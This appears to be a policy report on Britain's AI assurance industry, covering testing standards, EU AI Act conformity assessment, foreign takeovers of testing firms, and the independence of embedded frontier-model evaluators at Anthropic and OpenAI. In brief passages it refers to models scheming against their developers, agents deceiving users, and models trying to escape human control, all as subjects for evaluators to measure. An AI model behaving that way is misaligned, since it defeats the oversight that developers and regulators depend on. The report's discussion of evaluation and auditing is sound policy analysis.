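The AI Verify Foundation's scheme for testers is separate from this network, so its accreditation will impress foreign customers only if they know and respect the scheme. Singapore is trying to solve this by making its methods international. In April 2026 it proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmark tests of generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The proposal builds on Singapore's own testing guides, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). If other countries adopt the standard, firms trained in Singapore will already know the method.

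Singapore and NIST have also published a "crosswalk", a document that matches the checks in Singapore's framework with those in the American one. The AI Verify Foundation says this helps businesses that operate in both countries. A company can reuse its evidence, but neither government has promised to accept the other's certificates.

The rules are stricter when a law requires the assessment, because the law then determines which standard applies and who may issue the certificate. Under EU product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the Commission has officially listed) is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. If the law calls for an outside assessor, only a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for the task, can carry out the assessment.

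Without mutual recognition, a company has to pay to have its product tested again in each new country where it wants to sell. Swiss assessors could certify medical devices for the EU until 2021, when the EU declined to update that part of its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland. It did so after talks on their wider relationship failed, and nothing suggests that Swiss testing had become worse. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives inside the EU and use assessors there.

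### The AI Act creates less work for outsiders than it seems

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways thought the EU's AI Act already created demand for British assurance firms. The Act sets demanding requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, good data, record-keeping and human oversight, but it lets the makers of most of these systems check compliance themselves.

The EU's AI Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, such as employment, education, migration and essential services. Providers assess their own products in all of these areas except biometrics, which includes facial recognition software. A biometrics provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can either assess its own product or use a notified body. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has not fully applied them, it must use a notified body. AI that forms part of a regulated product generally goes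 through that product's existing approval process, where established assessors already have the customers.

British firms cannot rely on the Act to make thousands of employers and schools buy independent audits. Demand could still grow, because the Commission can extend compulsory outside assessment to the other seven areas. Providers may also hire consultants to prepare for their own assessments.

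The requirements will also arrive later than firms had planned for. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, six days before that deadline, according to the dates in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out, are:

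| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies time to obtain the standards and guidelines they needed. The European standard for quality management under the Act was still a draft in February 2026, when DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* appeared. ISO/IEC 42001 cannot simply take its place, because it was designed to help an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act addresses harm to other people's health, safety and rights.

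The delay gives British firms 16 more months to prepare, but it also postpones the orders they expected. A large certification company can rely on income from its other business in the meantime, but a start-up that hired staff for August 2026 may not survive that long.

Other duties took effect earlier. Since 2 December 2026, older systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text have had to comply with the Act's transparency rules, as AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* explains. Providers must mark the output in a form that machines can detect, which creates a market for content authentication, a type of assurance technology in the wide sense.

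The most promising demand for British specialists may come from the EU's rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice signed by several leading developers also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. These evaluators do not have to be notified bodies or have an office in the EU, so a London firm can compete for the work now.

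### Article 39 and the missing agreement

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows assessors established outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has concluded an agreement with their country. The assessors must also meet the requirements in Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Those requirements include technical competence, liability insurance, confidentiality and independence from the companies they assess.

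Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets a foreign firm assess high-risk systems in the EU if its country has an agreement with the EU and the firm meets the Act's requirements for assessment bodies. A British firm can work towards the requirements by hiring good people and buying insurance, but it can do nothing about the agreement. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wrote that recognition under Article 39 would let British organisations do this work, and recommended a memorandum of understanding between DSIT, the US Commerce Department and the EU's AI Office. Such a memorandum could help officials agree on testing methods, but it would not normally be the kind of agreement Article 39 requires, which member states' governments would have to approve.

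The trade deal Britain signed with the EU in 2020 has no general provision for the two sides to recognise each other's product assessors. Britain asked for one, but the EU refused. The EU's chief negotiator openly questioned whether the EU should help Britain remain a certification centre for the European market. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to negotiate on food, electricity and emissions trading, but not on product assessment. No later agreement covering AI assessors appears to exist.

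Britain accepts the EU's CE mark on many kinds of goods, so a manufacturer can often use one European assessment to sell in both markets. A British assessment does not give the same access to the EU market. Accepting the CE mark keeps costs low for British importers and is convenient for shoppers, but it gives manufacturers a reason to choose an EU assessor.

Britain also has little to offer the EU in exchange on AI. An agreement can let British assessors certify products against EU rules and EU assessors certify them against British rules. But Britain has no general requirement for outside assessment of AI, so EU assessors would gain almost nothing from being able to certify against its rules. A deal covering many products would offer both sides more, but AI would have to wait for agreement on the rest.

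DSIT commissioned research on how the AI Act might interact with the British market, but none of the actions in its 2025 roadmap dealt with recognition by the EU. It also considered certificates for testing methods, which would help exporters mainly with customers who are free to choose their assessor.

### A firm in Leeds and a buyer in Germany

Suppose a car parts manufacturer in Stuttgart wants software that ranks job applicants, and a firm in Leeds offers to assess it. Recruitment is a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, but the vendor assesses its own product. From December 2027 the vendor will have to complete that assessment, declare that the software complies with the Act and put the CE mark on it. Neither the Leeds firm nor a German one could make the declaration on the vendor's behalf.

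The manufacturer may still want independent evidence that the software does not reject good candidates because of their age or sex. It can hire the Leeds firm to test for this without any recognition agreement. Personal data can be sent from Germany to Britain because the EU accepts British data protection as adequate. The firm will need testers who understand German CVs and discrimination law. It should also use the European standards as they become available, since the manufacturer will want evidence that is compatible with the vendor's.

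German employment law may help a British assurance firm find work. When a works council, which represents employees, has to assess the introduction of AI, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. A British tester who can explain error rates to one in German could sell that service today.

Now suppose the buyer is an airport operator that wants facial recognition software to identify people in a crowd. Assume that data protection law permits this use and that the harmonised standards are not ready. The vendor then needs an assessment by a notified body, and a report from an assessor in Leeds would not meet that requirement. If the buyer were the police, the German market surveillance authority would act as the notified body, and private assessors would lose the main contract.

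The Leeds firm could still work for a notified body as a subcontractor, if the vendor agrees. The notified body must ensure that the firm meets the Act's requirements, and it remains responsible for the result and keeps the relationship with the customer. The firm's other option is to set up a company in the EU and apply for designation itself.

Some invented figures show when that would be worthwhile. A notified body charges €150,000 for an assessment that costs it €90,000 in staff and computing, leaving €60,000. As a subcontractor, the Leeds firm charges €60,000 for tests that cost €45,000, leaving €15,000. An EU subsidiary would cost another €1 million a year for managers, insurance and premises. To do better with the subsidiary than by subcontracting, the firm would need at least

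€1,000,000 / (€60,000 − €15,000) ≈ 22.2,

or 23 assessments a year. Few start-ups could count on 23 facial recognition customers. A large company that already certifies other products in the EU can add AI at much lower cost, which is one reason why the Act may favour established assessors.

BSI used to certify medical devices for the EU from Britain, and it stayed in that market after Brexit by building up a Dutch notified body. A European office like this can be almost as good as mutual recognition for the firm, but it is much worse for a government that wants jobs in Leeds, because wages paid in Amsterdam add to Dutch output.

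### A narrow niche or the whole field

Germany has better-known certifiers than Britain, the EU has paid for large test sites, and the United States has most of the leading developers. With an £11 million innovation fund, the British government cannot outspend them in every kind of assurance, and neither could Singapore. A broad industry would, however, be safer if one product failed.

Evaluating frontier models is the most obvious niche. AISI trains people in rare skills, customers need no local certificate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point to London organisations that have grown up around it, such as Apollo Research. But there are few customers. If ten developers each spent £20 million a year on outside evaluations and British firms won 40% of the work, those firms would earn £80 million a year. That would be a success for a few hundred specialists, but it is less than half a percent of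 the £18.8 billion in DSIT's larger projection for 2035. The developers could also ruin the business by doing more of the work themselves, and the US government could interrupt access to their models.

Finance would be a less glamorous niche with more customers. London has many banks and insurers, and a British testing firm could reach foreign markets through their overseas offices. The firm would sell its knowledge of credit scoring, fraud detection and financial rules, which a general AI tester would find harder to copy. It would do less for national security, and most of the jobs would probably be in London.

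Language and local knowledge limit how much work any exporter can win. In Singapore's sandbox, a Thai technology company had its chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A British firm could run the test software but would have to hire Thai speakers to judge many of the answers. It might earn more by selling its methods to a tester in Bangkok than by doing the testing itself.

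### National standards or common ones

A government can also protect its testers by writing a national standard that they know better than foreign testers do. Suppose a vendor could satisfy Britain and the EU with a single test costing £60,000. If Britain sets different rules, the vendor needs two tests at £50,000 each. A British firm is almost certain to get one of those jobs, but the vendor pays £40,000 more in total. If the vendor expects to make only £30,000 from British customers before testing costs, it will stay out of Britain, and British testers will get no work from it.

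Protected firms also learn skills that they cannot sell elsewhere. A British tester who spends five years applying rules that exist only in Britain will be less ready to compete in Germany. A separate standard is easier to justify for national products, such as a military system or the control software for the British power grid. Buyers of these products may need secrecy, and the testers were unlikely to export the work anyway.

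Britain has already limited its freedom to set its own standards. BSI remains a member of the European standards organisations, so British experts help to write the standards that support the AI Act. In return, BSI normally has to adopt European standards and withdraw British ones that conflict with them. Leaving would allow more distinctive British standards, but Britain would lose its say in the rules of a much larger market.

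### Brussels or Washington

Alignment with the EU would give British companies one set of requirements for both markets and strengthen the case for an agreement under Article 39. But Britain would have to follow laws it has no vote on, and the requirements can change shortly before they apply, as they did in July. The benefit would also be modest for AI alone, because the Act requires few outside assessments.

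US federal law does not generally require independent testing of AI, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. A British firm can therefore sell to an American company without being on an official list. Following American practice would suit frontier evaluators, whose main customers are American. But the work would be less dependable, because an administration can drop a policy within days, as President Trump did with his predecessor's executive order on AI.

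A tester can measure a system once and report the results in the AI Act's terms for a German customer and in NIST's for an American one, so individual firms do not have to choose between the two frameworks. Governments face that choice only when they make their own rules. Britain could keep both markets open by basing any compulsory test on international standards and publishing its own crosswalks to European and American requirements. This would be slower than writing a British rule, because many countries have to agree on an international standard. IMDA and EnterpriseSG expected more than 35 national bodies at the meeting that discussed Singapore's proposal.

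### What allies can share

Governments have already divided some of the public work of testing AI among themselves. In 2025 several national institutes tested AI agents together. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for cyber attacks. In an earlier exercise, institutes checked models' safeguards in ten languages, and no single country could easily have found native speakers of all ten.

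This kind of co-operation also produces methods that several governments trust, which makes later recognition easier. Each country still has to be able to check its allies' results, so sharing is safest for tests that a second country can repeat at low cost.

The firms will still compete. Singapore wants testers to do business there, Hesse wants a testing framework from Frankfurt to sell across industries, and Britain hopes for a large share of the world market. These aims can coexist while demand grows quickly. If growth disappoints, governments that have invested in local testers will be tempted to favour them in public purchasing, and firms from countries with small home markets will suffer most.

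Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI specialise in underdeveloped areas, such as verifying what AI developers are doing and tracing the actions of AI agents. Britain could offer that research to several countries without first having to outcompete TÜV or PwC. Governments would probably be the main customers at first, so the work would fit the security argument better than the argument for building a large export industry.

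## Who owns the assurers and who pays them

A British assurance industry could find plenty of customers and still disappoint its supporters. American companies might buy the best firms, leaving Britain dependent on foreign testers. Or the firms might stay British but write reports to please the clients who pay them. The official figures would show neither problem, because they count firms, workers and output.

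### Britain's early firms

In 2024, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways named four start-ups as part of Britain's head start in AI assurance. Advai has the closest ties to the British state, which is its best-known customer. Holistic AI, founded by researchers from University College London, sells software and audits to multinationals such as Unilever, and has offered audits under a New York City law on hiring software. Mindgard, a spin-out from Lancaster University, tests AI for security holes. In December 2024 it raised $8 million in a round led by .406 Ventures, a Boston investor. Aligned AI, in Oxford, tries to make AI behave properly in unfamiliar situations, which is closer to research than to a testing service.

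Foreign investors and customers help a young company, and Britain wants its firms to export. But a company with American investors and customers also has reasons to move its managers to America, even if nobody acquires it.

Deloitte's American firm bought Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland company that tested AI models for OpenAI and Anthropic. The briefing also cited this purchase as proof that "UK companies can establish a firm niche", but it is better evidence that large consultancies buy small specialists.

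Faculty, a bigger London company, has tested models for AISI and built AI for the NHS and the armed forces. In January 2026 Accenture, a consulting group registered in Dublin and listed in New York, agreed to buy it. Apollo Research is still a London organisation, but it has American funding from Juniper Ventures and most of the models it tests are American. Its *Scheming research* lists, for example, a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a London tester that wants to work closely with them may need an office there.

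### Who has been buying

Larger companies, most of them American, have bought many firms of this kind. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. In September 2025 the American company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, of Dublin, and Israel's Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, of Zurich. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for weaknesses.

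Humanloop, another spin-out from University College London, sold software for evaluating AI applications. In August 2025 Anthropic hired its founders and most of its team but did not buy the company's assets, so London lost the company without a takeover. When a business consists mostly of skilled people, a buyer may only need to hire them.

How much a foreign takeover matters depends on which benefit Britain wanted. For growth and regional jobs, the location of the work matters more than the owner. Suppose a firm produces £5 million of gross value added, of which £4.5 million is wages and £0.5 million is profit. If an American company buys it and keeps the staff in Britain, only the profit goes abroad, and the buyer has paid the British shareholders for it. If the buyer moves half the jobs to California, Britain also loses up to £2.25 million in wages, depending on what the displaced staff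 earn in new jobs.

Ownership matters for security even if the staff stay in Britain. An American parent company has to obey American export rules, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models in June. If the US government restricted a testing tool, the parent might have to stop its British subsidiary from using it on the British power grid, even though the subsidiary's staff would still have the skills to do the work.

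### How Britain screens takeovers

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine a takeover, impose conditions on it or block it. In 17 sensitive areas of the economy, the buyer must notify the government before it acquires more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, and again before it passes 50% and 75%. Officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a fuller assessment. A notifiable deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher.

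AI is one of the 17 areas, but the 2021 regulations cover only companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A firm that uses AI agents to attack a customer's systems and find weaknesses is probably covered. A firm that audits a recruitment tool with ordinary statistics or reads governance documents probably is not. A tester with secret military work may fall under the separate areas for defence and for critical suppliers to government. In 2025 ministers consulted on revising the list but did not propose a separate category for assurance.

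Ministers can also call in deals outside the 17 areas, including purchases of assets such as software and smaller stakes that give the buyer influence. They can do so for up to five years after a deal if nobody notified them. But hiring a team doesn't involve buying shares or assets, so the Act would not cover a case like Humanloop's.

The government may use these powers only to protect national security, so it cannot block a sale just because the buyer will close an office in Bristol. It also clears nearly all deals. In the year to March 2025, it received 1,143 notifications and let about 95% of the deals it reviewed proceed without a fuller assessment. American buyers have usually had little trouble, since the United States is Britain's closest ally.

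Conditions on foreign takeovers are more promising than bans. Ministers could let an American company buy a tester that works on the power grid, on condition that the buyer keeps the relevant staff, tools and records in Britain. Government departments could get similar protection through a contract clause that requires notice of any sale and lets them keep using the tools. Such clauses would be simpler than screening and also work for firms that the Act does not cover.

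### What the Sovereign AI Fund could do

The UK government's *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’* announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in March 2026, as part of a package meant to keep promising AI and quantum companies in Britain. Investment can do this because a firm that can raise money at home has less reason to seek it abroad, and its owners can wait longer before selling it.

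The state can own shares in a firm and still have no say in its sale. If the fund puts £5 million into a firm worth £40 million beforehand, it owns £5 million of £45 million, or about 11%. Investors' contracts often let a majority of shareholders force the rest to sell to a buyer who offers to take over the whole company. The fund would therefore have to negotiate a veto, a right to match any offer, or a promise that the firm will repay its public support if it leaves the country. The government already holds special shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce that restrict foreign control.

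Large stakes across the industry would be expensive. If the 84 specialist firms that DSIT counted were worth £20 million each on average, a quarter of all of them would cost

84 × £20 million × 0.25 = £420 million,

or most of the fund, which also has to support British companies that build models, chips and robots. A veto over the few firms that do sensitive work would cost far less.

British ownership would also leave some dependence on foreign companies. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting argues that organisations can control their data and infrastructure and still depend strategically on a foreign company for the most capable models. Tristan Shortland of Infinity Group, an IT company, adds that "sovereignty doesn't automatically create capability". A British-owned tester would still depend on a foreign company if it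 used an American model to design its attacks or write its reports.

### Why a ban on foreign buyers could backfire

Investors in start-ups make most of their money when somebody buys the company or it joins the stock market. Suppose an investor can pay £2 million for a fifth of a testing firm that has a one-in-five chance of a £100 million sale and will otherwise be worth nothing. The stake is worth, on average,

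0.2 × 0.2 × £100 million = £4 million.

If the law excludes foreign buyers and the best British offer is £45 million, the average falls to £1.8 million, less than the investor has to pay. The firm may then never get started, or its founders may register it in Delaware, so a law meant to keep the firm in British ownership could prevent it from being set up in Britain at all.

Foreign takeovers can also bring benefits. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and many of its researchers still work in London. Founders who sell a company may use the money to start or fund another.

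Investors have an interest in exaggerating the danger. The loss is also smaller if British buyers would pay nearly as much as foreign ones, or if founders know the rules from the start. This favours telling a small number of firms, before they take secret contracts, that a sale will need approval. The state has little reason to interfere in the sale of a firm that tests shopping chatbots.

### When the client pays

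Even a wholly British firm can be of little use if its clients influence its findings. Suppose a tester earns £50,000 a year from a software vendor and expects four more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, its expected cost is

0.4 × 4 × £50,000 = £80,000.

A soft report costs the tester money only if somebody exposes it. If the chance of that is 5%, an honest report is more profitable only when exposure would cost the tester more than £1.6 million, which is more than many start-ups are worth. A large consultancy has more reputation to lose, but it may also hope to sell the same client far bigger contracts. Most testers also care about their work, so the calculation describes a pressure on them and does not predict what they will do.

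The best evidence on this pressure comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

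An AI regulator or an insurer could use the same design. It would work best for tests that a second team can repeat, such as counting missed cancers on a fixed set of scans. It would work less well for predicting whether an AI agent will deceive its users, because experts disagree about how to measure that. Professional certification may teach testers to resist pressure, but the client still controls the fee.

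Firms that evaluate frontier models also depend on the developer for access, as AISI does.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access like that of their own employees. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to provide this access to a team from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The team's six members work at Anthropic with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

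OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses their inner workings. The table compares three assessments for which the assessors, or people who follow their work, have described the terms in some detail.

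| Assessment | Size | What the company can keep out of print, or ask to remove |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months, six people | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

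In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3.

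METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, because it could help other developers speed up. METR could tell readers about the removal and list much of what was missing. Readers still have to take part of the argument on trust, even though METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

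British MPs have run into the same difficulty. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title. He pointed out that a committee can read commercial secrets without publishing them, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Confidential access would let someone other than the company and its chosen assessor check the evidence.

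OpenAI's terms differ between assessors. In the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the participating staff, decides on requests for more access and sees the report before publication. Transluce keeps editorial control, can tell the public when a refusal or redaction affected its conclusions, and will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing results about internal models could matter a great deal, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it.

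Apollo's agreement has a better rule on negative findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but it would be harder to defend if OpenAI released the model in the meantime.

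In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said this was much less than OpenAI had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with a complaint about the company may well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

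### Ties that remain without a fee

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, though they accept free use of models or computing power. METR gets its money from other sources, and in August 2026 it reported funding commitments of about $71 million over six months. Taking no fee avoids the conflict of interest that a fee creates, but donors can have interests too, so an evaluator should disclose who its donors are and whether those donors own shares in AI companies.

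It also complicates the industrial argument. If the most respected evaluators of frontier models refuse developers' money, their work earns Britain no export revenue, and commercial firms have to compete with a free service. Their work may be very valuable for safety but add little to the market that the forecasts describe.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent even without a fee. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff for the task, and notes that Anthropic can end its access at any time.

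The last point is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. The social ties are harder to avoid, since few people in the field have the necessary skills and many of them have worked together. METR disclosed its ties and Anthropic's redactions, which is some evidence of good faith, but the ties and redactions remain. A British tester that knew nobody at Anthropic would be more independent but might also miss more problems.

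Commercial ties deserve the same attention. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. It has chosen Accenture as another evaluator, and in December 2025 the two companies agreed to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models and sell services built on them. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it benefits when customers trust Claude. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's current role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so its work may well make the models safer, but outsiders should not treat it as an auditor.

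Repeated work for one developer can also compromise an assessor's judgement. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on testing the company's methods for preventing models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages scheming. Its experience makes it well qualified, but it may be slow to notice a flaw in methods it helped to study. Accountancy rules address this risk by limiting how long one partner can audit the same company and what other services the firm can sell to it. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

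### How bad the tools are

An independent tester can still be wrong if the tools are poor. DSIT cited a figure of 38% for AI governance tools with potentially harmful metrics. That figure comes from the World Privacy Forum's December 2023 report *Risky Analysis*, which reviewed 18 tools, although seven of 18 would be 39%.

The Forum's researchers checked whether each tool's documents mentioned, recommended or used three methods that other scholars had criticised. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate which inputs most influenced a model's decision. Other researchers had shown that a developer can build a biased model that appears unbiased under both. The third is an American rule of thumb for hiring, under which a company should look for discrimination if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. An employer that accepts 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women just passes.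 The rule can miss real discrimination, and it has little legal meaning outside the United States.

The 18 tools came mostly from governments and international organisations, and many were guides or frameworks. The finding is therefore a warning about official advice and provides little evidence about the products British firms sell. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of all such tools, the true share of faulty ones could plausibly be between 20% and 61%. A tool counted as faulty because of what its documents contained, whether or not anyone had been harmed. SHAP can be useful to an engineer who knows its limits.

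DSIT's conclusion that quality is unclear is still reasonable, but the 38% should not be used as a failure rate for the British industry. To measure that rate, officials could give several firms the same AI system with known faults and count the faults each firm finds.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant checks a company's books against rules that the whole profession knows, but an assessor of frontier AI models often has to invent the method and then persuade other experts that it works. That is difficult when most of the evidence is secret, so redactions do more damage in frontier assessments than in accounting.

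### The state as promoter and judge

The British government wants the assurance industry to grow and also wants to know whether its work is good. These aims can conflict in the short run, although they agree in the long run because customers will leave an industry that sells worthless certificates. A strict exam for testers would reduce the number of qualified people when ministers hoped to announce more jobs, and a study that found serious faults in British audits would embarrass the department that had promoted them abroad.

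Britain has some safeguards. UKAS operates separately from ministers, and AISI is no longer in the same department as support for emerging industries. But techUK, whose members include firms that sell assurance, helps lead the consortium that is preparing the new profession. Its members know the work and should help write the standards. Hospitals and other buyers would be better judges of whether the standards are strict enough, because they have no products to sell.

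People also move between these roles. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, co-founded Entrepreneur First, which Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways praised for promoting assurance start-ups. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told MPs that officials learned on 31 July of Clifford's plan to join Anthropic and agreed safeguards in August that would let him keep the chair. Under these safeguards, Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic.

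On 4 September Chi Onwurah MP wrote that Clifford's two roles created "a clear conflict of interest", and asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage in this way. Clifford resigned two days later but stayed until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. During those two months ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. Nothing in the correspondence suggests that Clifford misused the position. But the chair of an agency that funds AI research learns which ideas are promising before they are public, and still has that knowledge after changing jobs.

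A ban on such moves would also make recruitment harder, because AISI hires from AI companies and fewer experts would join if they could not go back. A paid waiting period of six months or a year might cost the state £100,000 for a senior tester. That is a small sum for protecting what the tester knows about several competitors' unreleased models.

### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child abuse images, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias. Such critics argue that people are already losing jobs,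 loans or benefits because of biased software, while some of the harms the AI Security Institute studies have not yet happened.

Kyle replied that the institute's work would not change, and that the new name reflected what it already did. The government also relies on existing regulators to deal with bias. The Equality Act already forbids employers to discriminate, whether or not they use software, and the data protection regulator can investigate how a company uses personal information. There is also a practical argument, since a hundred experts in cyber attacks and biology would not necessarily be good at auditing recruitment tools.

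The division of labour is sensible if the regulators have the skills and the money. But a hospital that doubts a bias audit of its X-ray software has to get a second opinion from somewhere other than AISI. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested facial recognition for the police, is a good candidate to provide one. Ministers could pay it to repeat a random sample of private bias audits each year and publish the results, as the researchers did with the factories in Gujarat.
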